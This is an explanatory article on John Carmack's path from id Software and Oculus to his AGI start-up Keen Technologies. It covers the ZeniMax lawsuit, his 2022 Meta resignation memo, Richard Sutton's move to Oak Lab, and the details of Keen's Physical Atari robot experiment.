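# John Carmack: from Oculus and Meta to Keen Technologies

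## From id Software to the resignation from Meta

John Carmack is an American programmer who co-founded the game studio id Software and served as chief technology officer (CTO) of the virtual-reality company Oculus. Since the end of 2022 he has worked full-time on Keen Technologies, a small company trying to build artificial general intelligence. As of December 2026, Keen has published one large experiment, in which a robot learns to play Atari games. Keen's best-known researcher, Richard Sutton, left in July 2026 to found the company Oak Lab.

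Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks people can. Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers that are set during training, rather than on rules written by hand. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Developers of language models also use this kind of training, but Keen's research centres on it.

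### Games and rockets

At id, founded in 1991, Carmack was the lead programmer of Commander Keen, Wolfenstein 3D, Doom and Quake. Home computers of the time were too slow to redraw a whole moving scene for every frame, so much of the job was finding work the program could skip. In *John Carmack*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described using this approach as a teenager on an Apple II. His program used the machine's fast text-scrolling routine to shift the whole picture up a line, then drew only the new strip at the bottom. He said he spent most of his first couple of decades of programming making things run two to ten times faster than the obvious method allowed. Other studios licensed id's engines, the software that draws and runs a game's world, for series such as Half-Life and Call of Duty.

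After layoffs at Microsoft's Xbox business hit id Software hard in 2026, Carmack said he was saddened but not outraged (Parreno, 2026, *id Software Co-Founder John Carmack Believes The Studio Became A "Marginal Business"*). He had not seen the accounts but suspected that id earned Microsoft little, and added that "games need to succeed, not just be beloved".

From about 2000 Carmack also funded a rocket company, Armadillo Aerospace, spending over a million dollars a year. Its small group of hobbyists aimed for suborbital flight and eventually orbit. They won $350,000 in 2008 and $500,000 in 2009 in a NASA contest for lunar landers. The company went into hibernation in 2013. Keen resembles Armadillo more than it resembles id because it has a few people working on a long, uncertain technical project, with no product due soon.

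### Oculus and the ZeniMax suit

Carmack took up virtual reality (VR) as a side interest while he was still at id. In 2012 he got a prototype of the Rift headset from its inventor, Palmer Luckey, modified it and showed it running a version of Doom 3 at the E3 trade fair. Luckey's new company, Oculus VR, hired Carmack as CTO in August 2013. ZeniMax Media, id's parent company, did not want to support the Rift, and Carmack resigned from id that November. Four months later Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, announced that it would buy Oculus for $2 billion.

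ZeniMax sued Oculus and Luckey in May 2014 and later added Facebook, Carmack and Oculus's chief executive, Brendan Iribe. It argued that the VR work Carmack had done as an id employee belonged to ZeniMax, that Oculus had built the Rift on that work, and that Luckey had broken a 2012 non-disclosure agreement. In 2016 it also alleged that Carmack had copied thousands of documents to a USB drive during his last days at id, then returned to the premises for a VR development tool. A forensic expert who examined Carmack's computer for the court reported that some sworn statements in the case were inaccurate.

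In February 2017 the jury awarded ZeniMax $500 million. Oculus owed $300 million, chiefly for breaking the non-disclosure agreement, while Iribe owed $150 million and Luckey $50 million. The jury did not hold Carmack liable, and it found that none of the defendants had stolen trade secrets. Carmack still disputed ZeniMax's description of the copied files and said all the data was accounted for. In June 2018 the judge halved the damages to $250 million and added $54 million in interest, and by that December ZeniMax had settled with Facebook and Oculus for an undisclosed sum. Carmack had meanwhile sued ZeniMax for $22.5 million still owed from its purchase of id, and he settled that claim in October 2018.

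### The consulting role and the turn to AI

At Oculus, Carmack led the work on mobile headsets, which run on the kind of chip found in a phone and need no separate computer. In November 2019 he moved from CTO to consulting CTO, a part-time advisory job. He said at the time that it would take only a "modest slice" of his working time, according to Road to VR's *VR Industry Luminary John Carmack Quits Meta*. He kept access to Meta's leadership and continued to give a long technical talk at Connect, the company's annual VR conference.

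In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview from early 2023, Carmack said he had followed AI for years only as a technically minded bystander. Around 2019 he spent a week alone with a computer and a stack of reference material, rebuilding the basic methods of machine learning from scratch so that he could talk seriously with a researcher. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, then invited him to a conference run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The invitation turned out to be an attempt to recruit him, and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were there to help make the pitch.

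Carmack, who then had only a baseline knowledge of the field, was flattered but did not take the job. He asked Sutskever for a reading list. Sutskever gave him about 40 research papers and told him that if he really learned them, he would know 90% of what mattered. Carmack read them all. His five-year contract from Facebook's purchase of Oculus was also running out, and he already disagreed with Meta about strategy and thought that large fractions of its VR money were "really poorly spent".

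Three years before he resigned, Carmack was already dissatisfied and had an alternative in artificial general intelligence. By August 2022 that work had become Keen Technologies, which had raised $20 million from investors. The frustrations he described in his farewell memo were part of why he left, and the appeal of Keen was at least as important.

### The memo of December 2022

Carmack resigned on 16 December 2022 in a post to Meta's staff. After parts of it leaked to Business Insider, he published the whole text on Facebook, objecting that the press had picked out a few choice bits. UploadVR's *John Carmack ‘Wearied Of The Fight’ As He Exits Meta* reproduces the post in full.

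It opens by praising the Quest 2, the headset Meta was then selling, as almost exactly what Carmack had wanted from the beginning. The headset had mobile hardware, cameras on the device to track movement, a sharp screen, optional streaming from a PC and a low price. Millions of people were getting value from it despite Carmack's many complaints about the software. Carmack thought Meta could have got there faster with different decisions, but that it had built something "pretty close to The Right Thing".

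Carmack complained that Meta had a ridiculous amount of people and resources but constantly squandered effort, and wrote that the organisation was working at "half the effectiveness that would make me happy". He was judging Meta by his own standard, and he partly acknowledged that the figure was imprecise by imagining colleagues who would put their own efficiency at a quarter.

The other number in the memo is "a 5% GPU utilization number in production", which Carmack said he found offensive. He meant it as a metaphor for Meta's organisation, not as a measurement of its chips or staff. A GPU is the chip that draws a headset's images, and utilisation is the share of its capacity in use, so taken literally the number would mean that Meta was shipping software that left 95% of the chip idle. In an edit to the published version, Carmack explained that several people had missed the point and that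 the line was "overly poetic". He was comparing how it felt to look at Meta's organisation with seeing a tragically low figure in a profiling tool, the software that programmers use to find where a program wastes time.

Carmack's third claim is about his influence. He wrote that a good fraction of his complaints were resolved his way after a year or two, as evidence piled up, but that he had never managed to stop bad ideas before they did damage or to set a direction that a team would stick to. This would be the easiest part of the memo to check if he had named any cases, but he didn't. Carmack also called the problem "self-inflicted". He could have moved to Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park after the acquisition and fought it out with successive leaders, but he preferred to keep programming and expected to hate the politics and probably lose. That admission weakens the memo as evidence about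 Meta in particular, because a part-time adviser who lives in Dallas and stays out of internal politics would have trouble steering most large companies.

At the end of his resignation note, Carmack wrote that he was tired of the fight and had a start-up to run. But he thought the fight was "still winnable" and that no company was better placed than Meta to bring VR to most of the world.

In a follow-up on Twitter, which Road to VR quoted, Carmack wrote of a notable gap with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on various strategic issues, which the memo had not mentioned. Their disagreement was already partly public. Meyer (2021), in *John Carmack, a key architect of Facebook’s metaverse, is pretty bearish*, reported on the Connect conference of October 2021, where Zuckerberg presented the metaverse, a shared virtual world in which people would meet as avatars, as the company's future.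 Carmack said there that the metaverse was worth having but that setting out to build it was a poor way to get it. He said the idea attracted "architecture astronauts", designers who like to think at the highest level and avoid the details. He feared that Meta could spend years, and possibly the work of thousands of people, on things that made little difference to how customers used their headsets.

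Carmack said that Meta's own VR meeting app began to stutter at 16 participants, so the VR leads could not hold their meeting in it. He said that moving the graphics work to remote servers would be expensive and would shut out people with slow connections. He also doubted the social premise, since many of the luxuries people pay for, such as a private office or a private beach, let them get away from other people.

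Later accounts easily conflate two complaints Carmack made about Meta, but evidence for one does not necessarily support the other. In 2021 he thought the company was pursuing the wrong goal, whereas in his 2022 memo he thought the goal was roughly right but that Meta was pursuing it inefficiently.

### How the complaint has held up

Meta's immediate response did not address it. Andrew Bosworth, by then Meta's CTO, warmly thanked Carmack on Twitter for his technical prowess and relentless focus on creating value for people. Meta pointed to that tweet when Mollman (2022) asked for comment for *Tech titan John Carmack leaves Meta*.

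Four months earlier, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Carmack had recalled an exchange with Bosworth that comes closer to a defence of Meta. Carmack had told Bosworth that Meta should have hired only people who program in C++, a language that gives close control over the hardware, instead of mixing three languages within one project. Bosworth answered that a company with thousands of programmers could not find enough who knew C++. On that view, some of what Carmack saw as waste is unavoidable in a company that large. Dan Luu, a former Twitter engineer whom Mollman quotes, similarly observed that the most effective people he had talked to at large companies all described fighting an organisation that sabotaged itself. Luu's observation makes Carmack's account more believable but also less specific to Meta.

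The accounts of Reality Labs, the Meta division that makes headsets and smart glasses, may provide harder evidence. The annual figures in the table below come from Meta (2026), and the quarterly figures come from TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) and Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Source |
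|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.15 billion | $17.7 billion | Meta |
| 2025 | $2.21 billion | $19.2 billion | Meta |
| January–March 2026 | $402 million | about $4 billion | TechSpot |
| April–June 2026 | $431 million | $4.6 billion | TechSpot |
| July–September 2026 | $443 million | $4.13 billion | Output Lag |

In 2025 the division lost about $8.70 for every dollar of sales. TechSpot estimated the division's losses from late 2020 to mid-2026 at roughly $88 billion, and the third-quarter loss brings the total to about $92 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027.

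These losses are enormous, but they are less relevant to the memo than their size suggests. An operating loss is spending minus sales, so a well-run laboratory whose product few people want yet could lose as much as a wasteful one, and a wasteful company with a popular product can make a large profit. Reality Labs also pays for the AI glasses, whose sales are growing and which the memo never mentions. Testing "half the effectiveness" would require knowing what a comparable team elsewhere achieved with the same people and money, which segment accounts don't show. Meta's wider finances are even less relevant. For example, its profit fell far short of expectations in the third quarter of 2026 because of a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement with US states.

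The cuts are more informative. TechSpot reports that Meta cut hundreds of jobs from the division and put Horizon Worlds, its main social VR app, into maintenance mode after a record quarterly loss of $6 billion at the end of 2025. GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3*, from October 2026, also reports studio closures and several rounds of layoffs during the year. Horizon Worlds is good evidence for what Carmack said in 2021, since Meta spent years on a virtual world and then stopped developing it. The cuts are narrower evidence for his 2022 memo, which warned that an organisation used to inefficiency would be ill prepared for competition or belt-tightening. The belt-tightening did come, but it is hard to tell whether old habits made it worse, because Meta was moving money to AI at the same time and might have cut a well-run division too.

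There is a little evidence that Meta can execute with the speed Carmack found missing. *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said on the October 2026 earnings call that a pocket-sized AI device called the Muse Charm had gone from concept to hardware in less than a year. But this is a chief executive's description of a single product that had yet to ship, nearly four years after the memo.

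Carmack's optimism about VR has held up less well than his criticism. Reality Labs' revenue fell 6% in the third quarter of 2026 because Meta sold fewer of the Quest headsets that Carmack had called nearly right. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would now release VR devices only when it had major breakthroughs, and would slow its VR investment to prioritize what it calls personal superintelligence. The next device, due in spring 2027, is a pair of VR glasses that weighs about 100 grams, connects by cable to a separate computing unit and costs $1,299.99. Unlike the headset in Carmack's memo, it is neither cheap nor self-contained. Meta has announced no new Quest.

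## Keen Technologies: its money, people and research bet

Keen raised $20 million in August 2022, four months before Carmack left Meta. Nat Friedman, former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, and Daniel Gross, co-founder of the start-up Cue, led the round. According to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022), the other backers included Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tobi Lütke of the e-commerce company Shopify, and the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Capital Factory. *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton, Canada, also lists the chip designer Jim Keller as a backer.

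### Why Carmack took other people's money

Carmack could have paid for Keen himself. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he could spend a million dollars a year for the rest of his life without it mattering to him. But when he funded his own work, he tended to drift. After going part-time at Oculus, he had planned to study AI as a "Victorian gentleman scientist", a rich amateur paying for his own experiments, and he kept wandering from one curiosity to the next. He rarely rented cloud computers, though he could easily afford them, so he bought a machine for a quarter of a million dollars and put it where he would notice when it was idle. He ran many more experiments after that. Raising money from investors put more of the same pressure on him, since he says he has an overactive sense of responsibility for what other people invest.

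On the podcast, Carmack said he and the investors had all discussed that Keen was a "low probability long term bet". In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he said he was offering them a non-negligible chance that he would personally work out some of the important pieces, not promising them the breakthrough. In his November 2019 announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Carmack had written that he wondered how he would fare with a problem whose solution was not in sight, and wanted to try one before he got too old.

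Carmack justified the bet to himself by its expected value, because it offered a couple of percent chance at something worth trillions. Two percent of $1 trillion is $20 billion, a thousand times what Keen raised. But this assumes that whoever solves the problem keeps the proceeds. Carmack expects the finished program to fit on a thumb drive that anyone could steal, although a thief would still need a data centre to run it. Bryan Chambers of Capital Factory gave a reason for investing that does not depend on Keen winning. He called the investment a "total moonshot" in Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's New Holy Grail* and said that any progress Keen made would also help other people's attempts.

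Carmack planned to spend slowly. He expected the work to take about ten years, which works out at $2 million a year, and wanted to find the missing ideas first rather than waste $100 million of someone's money on computers. He turned down Brendan Iribe, his former colleague at Oculus, who had proposed a company that would use AI to make content for games. Carmack thought that company was almost certain to be worth a billion dollars, but it would have distracted him from AGI.

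The 2022 round is the only one on record for Keen. In 2023, TechSpot's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* contrasted it with the more than $13 billion that Microsoft had put into OpenAI, 650 times as much. New companies now start with far more money than Keen has raised. In December 2026, Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion (60 times Keen's round) in the first round for Discovery Loop, a start-up that had already hired 43 people, according to Financial Times reporting collected on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page.

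Keen's staff has also been small. Carmack's early hires were Gloria Kennickell, an engineer from the Dallas area, and his brother Peter Carmack, who became chief financial officer. Keen had five people in September 2023, and Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots* described a team of six in 2025.

### The argument for a short program

Such a small company makes sense only if a few people could plausibly find what is missing, and Carmack thinks they could. He told Dallas Innovates that the progress of the previous decade came from a handful of fairly simple ideas, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he bet that fewer than six more were needed, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. He expects the code for AGI to run to tens of thousands of lines, few enough for one person to write. By his count, the Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million, more than anyone could type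 in a lifetime. After virtual reality, he also considered working on nuclear fission, but a reactor would have needed a decent-sized team and a lot of politics, which is partly why he chose AI.

The figure of six is hard to defend, because Carmack also said there were "unknown unknowns" in the way. In September 2023 he told Jesse Snyder of the Canadian news site The Logic that the field could not yet list the problems it had to solve. The number is best read as Carmack's way of saying he expects the answer to be simple.

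Carmack's main evidence for a short program is the human genome. It has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter holds two bits and the whole genome comes to about 775 megabytes. He estimates that roughly 40 megabytes of this is for the brain, and that it isn't tightly coded. This DNA produces a brain, so fairly short instructions for an intelligent being exist.

The estimate of tens of thousands of lines is harder to support. At 40 characters a line, 40 megabytes is about a million lines, while 50,000 lines is only 2 megabytes. Carmack's estimate therefore assumes that the genome's information could be written about 20 times more compactly. Existing AI programs are better evidence for it. He told Dallas Innovates that the core logic of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes only thousands of lines, on top of a large framework that other people wrote. The genome also relies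 on a framework that isn't counted in the 40 megabytes, because a cell has to read the DNA, and physics and chemistry do much of the building.

A short program can also be very hard to find. Two megabytes is 16 million bits, so there are 2^16,000,000 possible files of that size, and almost all of them are useless. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years of variation and selection in living animals to produce the human brain, and the length of the genome doesn't measure that search. Researchers don't search blindly, and Carmack suspects that the missing ideas are already in the literature, perhaps in papers from the 1970s to the 1990s, where they were tested on computers too small to show their value. If so, the search could be quick, but the length of the genome isn't evidence that it will be.

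Carmack's second number is the size of the brain, which has about 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. Parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, play a similar role to those connections. GPT-3 has 175 billion, so the brain is larger by a factor of about 570, or a little over nine doublings. Carmack thinks even that estimate is too pessimistic, because brains are slow and sloppy and computers can already imitate some of their sensory processing with fewer parameters. If one connection does about as much as one parameter, the necessary hardware was nearly within reach by 2022. But nobody knows whether it does. A living connection changes over time in ways a stored number does not, and it could do as much as many parameters or only a fraction of one.

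The comparison also conflicts with Keen's strategy, which can succeed only if ideas are scarcer than hardware. If size is most of what is missing, whoever can buy the most computers has the advantage. Carmack expected the first human-level system to need thousands of GPUs and to cost perhaps $1,000 an hour to run. At that price, $20 million would run it for a little over two years, with nothing left for developing it.

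The amount of experience needed looks more manageable for a small company. Carmack wants a system that can run at about 30 frames per second, so that people can talk to it and teach it as they would a child. A year at that rate is 30 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365, or about 946 million frames. At 10 kilobytes a frame, that is under 10 terabytes, so everything a toddler has ever seen would fit on one large hard drive.

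But a toddler starts with a brain that evolution has already prepared, and a program without that head start might need to watch for far more than a year or two. Consecutive frames are also nearly identical, so a billion of them contain much less information than a billion distinct frames would. Learning in real time also slows the research. Carmack would run the system faster when he had spare computing power, but human teachers cannot speed up, so testing an idea that depends on them could take months.

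### Searching where the large laboratories do not

Carmack also stays independent because of what he calls the groupthink of the big AI companies. He told Dallas Innovates it was almost bizarre to see OpenAI, then Google, then Facebook release an image generator within a couple of months. The companies hire from the same academic pool and read the same papers. They are also under pressure to stop at the first profitable product, which he compared to taking an early exit from a motorway.

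He took his justification from machine learning. Developers usually train a neural network by gradient descent, making many small changes that each reduce its error. This can lead to a solution that is not the best one, so researchers sometimes repeat the training from different random starting points. Carmack sees himself as one of those starting points, a systems engineer with experience that academics lack and blind spots that they could easily point out.

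The argument is a good one for some people working this way, but a weaker reason to expect Keen to succeed, because most random starting points are bad. Carmack himself said the bet "might pan out, it probably won't". The speed with which the laboratories copied each other shows only that they shared ideas, and shared ideas can be right. That speed is also a problem for Keen, because an insight that fits on an envelope would be easy for the laboratories to copy.

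Carmack was surprised in 2022 that so few wealthy technical people were trying something similar. Work outside the language-model mainstream has since become more common, and some of it has far more money than Keen. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* mentions Yann LeCun, who left Meta for a $1 billion effort to build systems that learn how the world works, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and is now also pursuing his own approach.

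### The objection from language models

Since Carmack first made this case, the large laboratories have pursued the approach he turned down, greatly improving language models with more data and computing power. These models now write software, prove new theorems and carry out long tasks. In 2022 Carmack described AGI as a "universal remote worker" that could do any job people do through a computer. Language models have come much closer to that than anything Keen has shown.

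Carmack has never dismissed large language models. He expected specialised AI to create trillions of dollars of value, and in April 2025, in remarks that Willison also quotes, he compared AI tools to power tools and said that refusing to use them to protect jobs was not a winning strategy. But he objects to how language models learn. Weights & Biases' *John Carmack on the Future of AI* reports that he said in a May 2025 talk that "LLMs can know everything without learning anything". A language model takes in an enormous amount during training, and then its parameters normally stay fixed. Carmack wants continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use. He had a similar reservation in 2022 about Gato, a DeepMind system that played many Atari games with a single network, because other reinforcement-learning programs had shown it how to play and it had not worked the games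 out for itself.

Richard Sutton, who worked with Carmack at Keen from 2023 to 2026, goes further. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but said they amount to 20 or 25 percent of intelligence. He and Javed, his former doctoral student, base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind in it that no amount of preparation can cover it. A system therefore has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton says the models succeed in mathematics because a program there can plan with exact rules that people have given it, while in most of life it would first have to learn how things work.

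The interviewers challenged Javed, although Sequoia is an investor in Keen. Sonya Huang asked why laboratories could not generate artificial training data once they ran out of human text. Javed replied that someone has to know which data would be useful, and gave the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. He argued that nobody would know what data to generate until an expert had worked out how to navigate that way, whereas the drone could learn by flying. Huang then pointed to self-driving cars that had learned mostly in simulation. Javed said that engineers had repeatedly corrected those simulators by hand, and that he wanted the system to do this work itself.

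Huang's best example was Cursor, a programming tool whose maker updates its autocomplete model based on how people use it. Javed accepted this as real continual learning but said it was inefficient, since Cursor pools data from thousands of users and no single user can teach the model anything in particular. Both therefore accept that parameters can change after release, but Sutton and Javed want them to change usefully in response to one stream of experience.

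It is unclear how much today's models lose by not doing this, and Sutton's "quarter of intelligence" is an opinion rather than a measurement. A model that keeps notes and is retrained every few months may be good enough for most work. Sutton and Javed have a stronger case when a model needs knowledge that exists in only one place, such as one customer's habits or the wear in one robot's motors.

### The partnership with Sutton

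Sutton was an unusually good match for Carmack's views. He is the principal founder of modern reinforcement learning, co-wrote its standard textbook with Andrew Barto, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that methods that use growing computing power keep beating methods that build in human knowledge. He was also available. Google had closed the DeepMind office in Edmonton where he worked, and its growing focus on language models was part of why he left, according to *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’* (Snyder, 2023).

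Carmack and Sutton announced the partnership in Edmonton on 25 September 2023. Sutton was to lead Keen's research while keeping his posts at Amii and the University of Alberta. Their stated goal was a "genuine AI prototype by 2030" that showed "signs of life". Carmack used that phrase for the first system most people would recognise as an intelligent, learning being. He told Snyder that he loosely had in mind the general intelligence of a toddler or young child. He also said that nobody had "line of sight" to a solution but, TechSpot reports, that there was "not that much left to do". These views are compatible if he thinks only a few pieces are missing but does not know what they are.

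Sutton brought a research programme with him, the 12-step Alberta Plan, which he had published with two university colleagues in 2022. He considers its second step, continual learning in neural networks, almost the most important because a system needs it to keep its picture of the world up to date. The later steps are about how a system can find its own abstractions and plan with them. Javed later joined Keen too. Keen has published so little that it is hard to say what each of them contributed.

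Keen's direction changed in these years. In 2022 Carmack called working in real time with physical objects an enormous handicap and said he would almost write off anyone who made it central to their approach. By 2025, according to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he was arguing that researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the agent acts, and Keen had built a robot to play Atari. That position is closer to Sutton's view that any simulation is tiny compared with the real world, though Carmack may have reached it on his own.

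### Oak Lab

On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced that they had left Keen to found Oak Lab, which The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* places in Toronto. Sutton praised Carmack and described the new company as following "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". In a post quoted in BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, he wrote that Oak Lab shares Keen's belief in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience at run time. He said the two differ on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. He called current methods "weak and inefficient" and said they needed fundamentally new ideas instead of more tweaks.

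Carmack had taken nearly the opposite position in early 2023. He told Dallas Innovates that the field could almost certainly reach AGI with existing deep learning tools, once someone worked out how to put the pieces together. If he still thinks so, this is more than a slight disagreement about where the missing insights are.

Oak Lab's first research post shows what Sutton and Javed want to replace. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, changes each of a network's parameters, also called weights, after every error. In the simplest network the rule is

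change in weight = step size × error × input

with the same step size for every weight. After a surprise, every active input takes some of the blame, including inputs that are pure noise. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD gives each weight its own step size. It raises the step size when a weight's recent changes point the same way, which suggests a real pattern, and lowers it when they keep cancelling out. Oak Lab's NetworkIDBD extends this to neural networks, and The Next Web reports that in the company's tests it found the real pattern where the standard method drowned in noise.

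Sutton thinks this will also prevent catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose old knowledge when it learns something new. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them. Another method, continual backprop, keeps adding fresh units with random weights so that the network can keep learning. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers could not simply apply these algorithms to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. This is a serious obstacle for a small laboratory trying to show that the methods work at scale.

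The long-term plan is an architecture called OaK (Options and Knowledge), in which an agent builds its own model of the world and plans with actions that extend over time (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). Oak Lab's target is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed admits that this is impossible today, since just holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but expects it to be possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that efficiency doubles every 18 months and so improves by a factor of 100 in ten years, which would reduce a system's power needs from 2,000 watts to 20. Over five years, the same rate gives only a factor of 10. Oak Lab would also have to get the system down to 2,000 watts first, which Javed thinks the right algorithm could do.

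Oak Lab plans to stay about as small as Keen, and Javed defends the approach much as Carmack did. He says the large laboratories are stuck in a local minimum, because any new method will perform worse before it performs better and they cannot accept that in their products. Carmack's reasoning about random starting points implies that two companies searching in different places are better for the field than one. Keen's investors plainly lose, because the person who was to lead the research now runs a competitor.

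The Next Web and BetaKit reported the departure without a comment from Carmack, and neither listed who was left. If the team of six in 2025 included Sutton and Javed, and nobody else has joined or left, Carmack now has three or four colleagues. He has a little over three years until the 2030 target that he and Sutton set.

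## Physical Atari: Keen's robot experiment

Keen's Atari robot learns by watching a screen and moving a joystick. Carmack showed an early version in May 2025 at Upper Bound, the annual conference that Amii holds in Edmonton. *Physical Atari* (June 2026) describes a sturdier version and two experiments with it. Khurram Javed, who designed the robot, wrote the paper with Joseph Modayil, Gloria Kennickell, Richard Sutton and Carmack.

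### A world that does not wait

Atari games became a standard test for reinforcement learning after 2013, when DeepMind trained programs to play them from the picture alone. Researchers normally use a software emulator of the console called the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). After each frame, the emulator waits for the agent to choose an action, then carries it out at once and shows the next frame, so an agent that takes an hour over each move gets the same score as one that takes a millisecond.

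"Reality is not a turn based game", Carmack wrote in *UpperBound 25 talk notes*. Javed and colleagues use the term real-time reinforcement learning for settings in which the world keeps changing while the agent decides, and they credit earlier researchers with studying it. The agent can act only as often as its network can finish computing, and its actions take effect after the picture that prompted them is out of date.

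Carmack reported that both problems hurt the newest methods most. Some of the programs that learn from the least data are orders of magnitude too slow to play live. Many of the strongest performers do very badly when actions are delayed, because their predictions assume that each action takes effect immediately. Older, simpler methods handle added delay better, though they still get worse, quickly at Breakout and more slowly at Ms. Pac-Man.

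Carmack was also not very impressed by what programs learn from the usual amount of practice. Researchers commonly report results after 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of nonstop play at 60 frames per second. A graduate student can reach a similar level in an hour or so. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, which starts with no experience, and Carmack granted that a baby who learned to play within a month of first opening its eyes would be impressive.

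Carmack pointed out that anyone can add a delay to a simulator with a couple of lines of code instead of building a robot, and he encouraged the audience to try it. Keen built the robot to find out what else simulators leave out, a question Carmack left open in the talk.

### Carmack's change of mind about bodies

In 2022, Carmack objected to working with physical objects because of his experience building rockets. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that everything in rocketry eventually fails and that the fifth copy of a part can come out differently from the first four. He thought robot bodies would be enormously valuable once AGI existed but would not help anyone develop it.

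Keen therefore originally planned to do its research in virtual environments. Carmack imagined an endless wall of video, part television and part games, that an agent could explore out of curiosity. Keen then experimented with games for the Sega Master System, a 1980s console, partly "to be a little contrarian". Carmack later moved to Atari because there was so much earlier work to compare results with, and because commercial games are not designed to make a researcher's favorite idea look good.

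Carmack gave only a short explanation for then building a robot. The slides for Keen Technologies' *Research Directions* talk describe it as "Kind of a stunt" and list "Contact with reality" among its attractions. Sutton's influence is hard to judge, because Carmack told Amii in 2023 that the two shared a focus on "agency and the temporal", but in 2022 he had already wanted any AGI to run in real time.

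The change is probably smaller than it looks. The notes contain no claim that AGI needs a body. Carmack offered the robot as a "reality check" for people who expect embodied AGI soon, suggesting that they ask their dancing humanoid to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. Keen used the robot to test learning algorithms, which is a much weaker commitment than the one Carmack had criticised in 2022. He seems to have changed his estimate of how much goes unnoticed in a simulator.

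### From the camera to the joystick

The 2025 version used a gaming laptop and an Atari 2600+, a modern remake of the console. The hardest part was reading the score, which the agent needs for its reward. Keen wrote several score readers and still worried that they would malfunction in front of the audience. It also dropped some games, such as Berzerk, which moves the score around the screen.

For the 2026 version, Keen replaced the console with the Atari Devbox, a small Raspberry Pi computer that runs ALE and has a five-inch display. The Devbox draws AprilTags, square black-and-white codes that cameras can read easily, around the game picture. This solved the score problem but made the robot's world tidier than a real living room.

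A camera photographs the display 30 times a second. Four tags mark the corners of the game image, so that the software can crop and straighten it wherever the camera is placed. Two more tags signal the reward. One shows +1, −1 or zero, and the other changes whenever a new non-zero reward arrives, so that the agent doesn't count two quick rewards as one.

The software shrinks the picture to 128 by 128 pixels and blends it into a running average in which the newest frame counts for one eighth. A neural network uses this smoothed picture and a summary of the agent's recent actions to estimate future reward as a single number. Most programs that play Atari games leave out past actions, but these matter more on a robot because some of its commands will not have affected the screen yet.

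The joystick has nine positions, each with the fire button up or down, which makes 18 possible actions. The agent chooses one on every second frame, or 15 times a second, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Two servo motors push the stick and a third presses the button. The Devbox reads the electrical signals from the joystick and keeps the game running at 60 frames per second whatever the robot does. The agent learns after it sends each action, so that learning does not delay the game.

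To measure the delay, Keen displayed a tag that commanded a particular movement and timed how long the joystick took to register it. Javed and colleagues found delays of 123 to 165 milliseconds depending on the movement, with most at about 165, roughly a person's reaction time. One camera frame lasts 33.3 milliseconds, so

165 ÷ 33.3 ≈ 5 frames

pass between an event and the robot's response, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action. Before one command has moved the stick, the agent has normally issued two more.

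A robot with a delay of 165 milliseconds is barely fast enough for some games. In *Assault*, an enemy shot can reach the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears, according to *AtariBench* (2026), a test of general-purpose AI models on 20 Atari games. That would leave at most 35 milliseconds for the robot's network, about the length of one camera frame. To survive reliably, the robot would have to learn to move before the shot appears.

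### How the agent learns

The agent improves its estimates by comparing them with what happened. For each moment it works out a target from the rewards of the next 12 frames, r₁ to r₁₂, and an estimate V of everything after them:

target = r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + … + 0.99¹¹ r₁₂ + 0.99¹² V

It then adjusts the network to bring its original estimate closer to the target. The factor of 0.99 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward one second away keeps 74% of its value and one ten seconds away keeps about 5%. The twelve frames last 0.4 seconds, and an action takes about five of them to reach the game. Only the rewards from the last seven can depend on that action, so the agent has to learn about longer-term effects through V.

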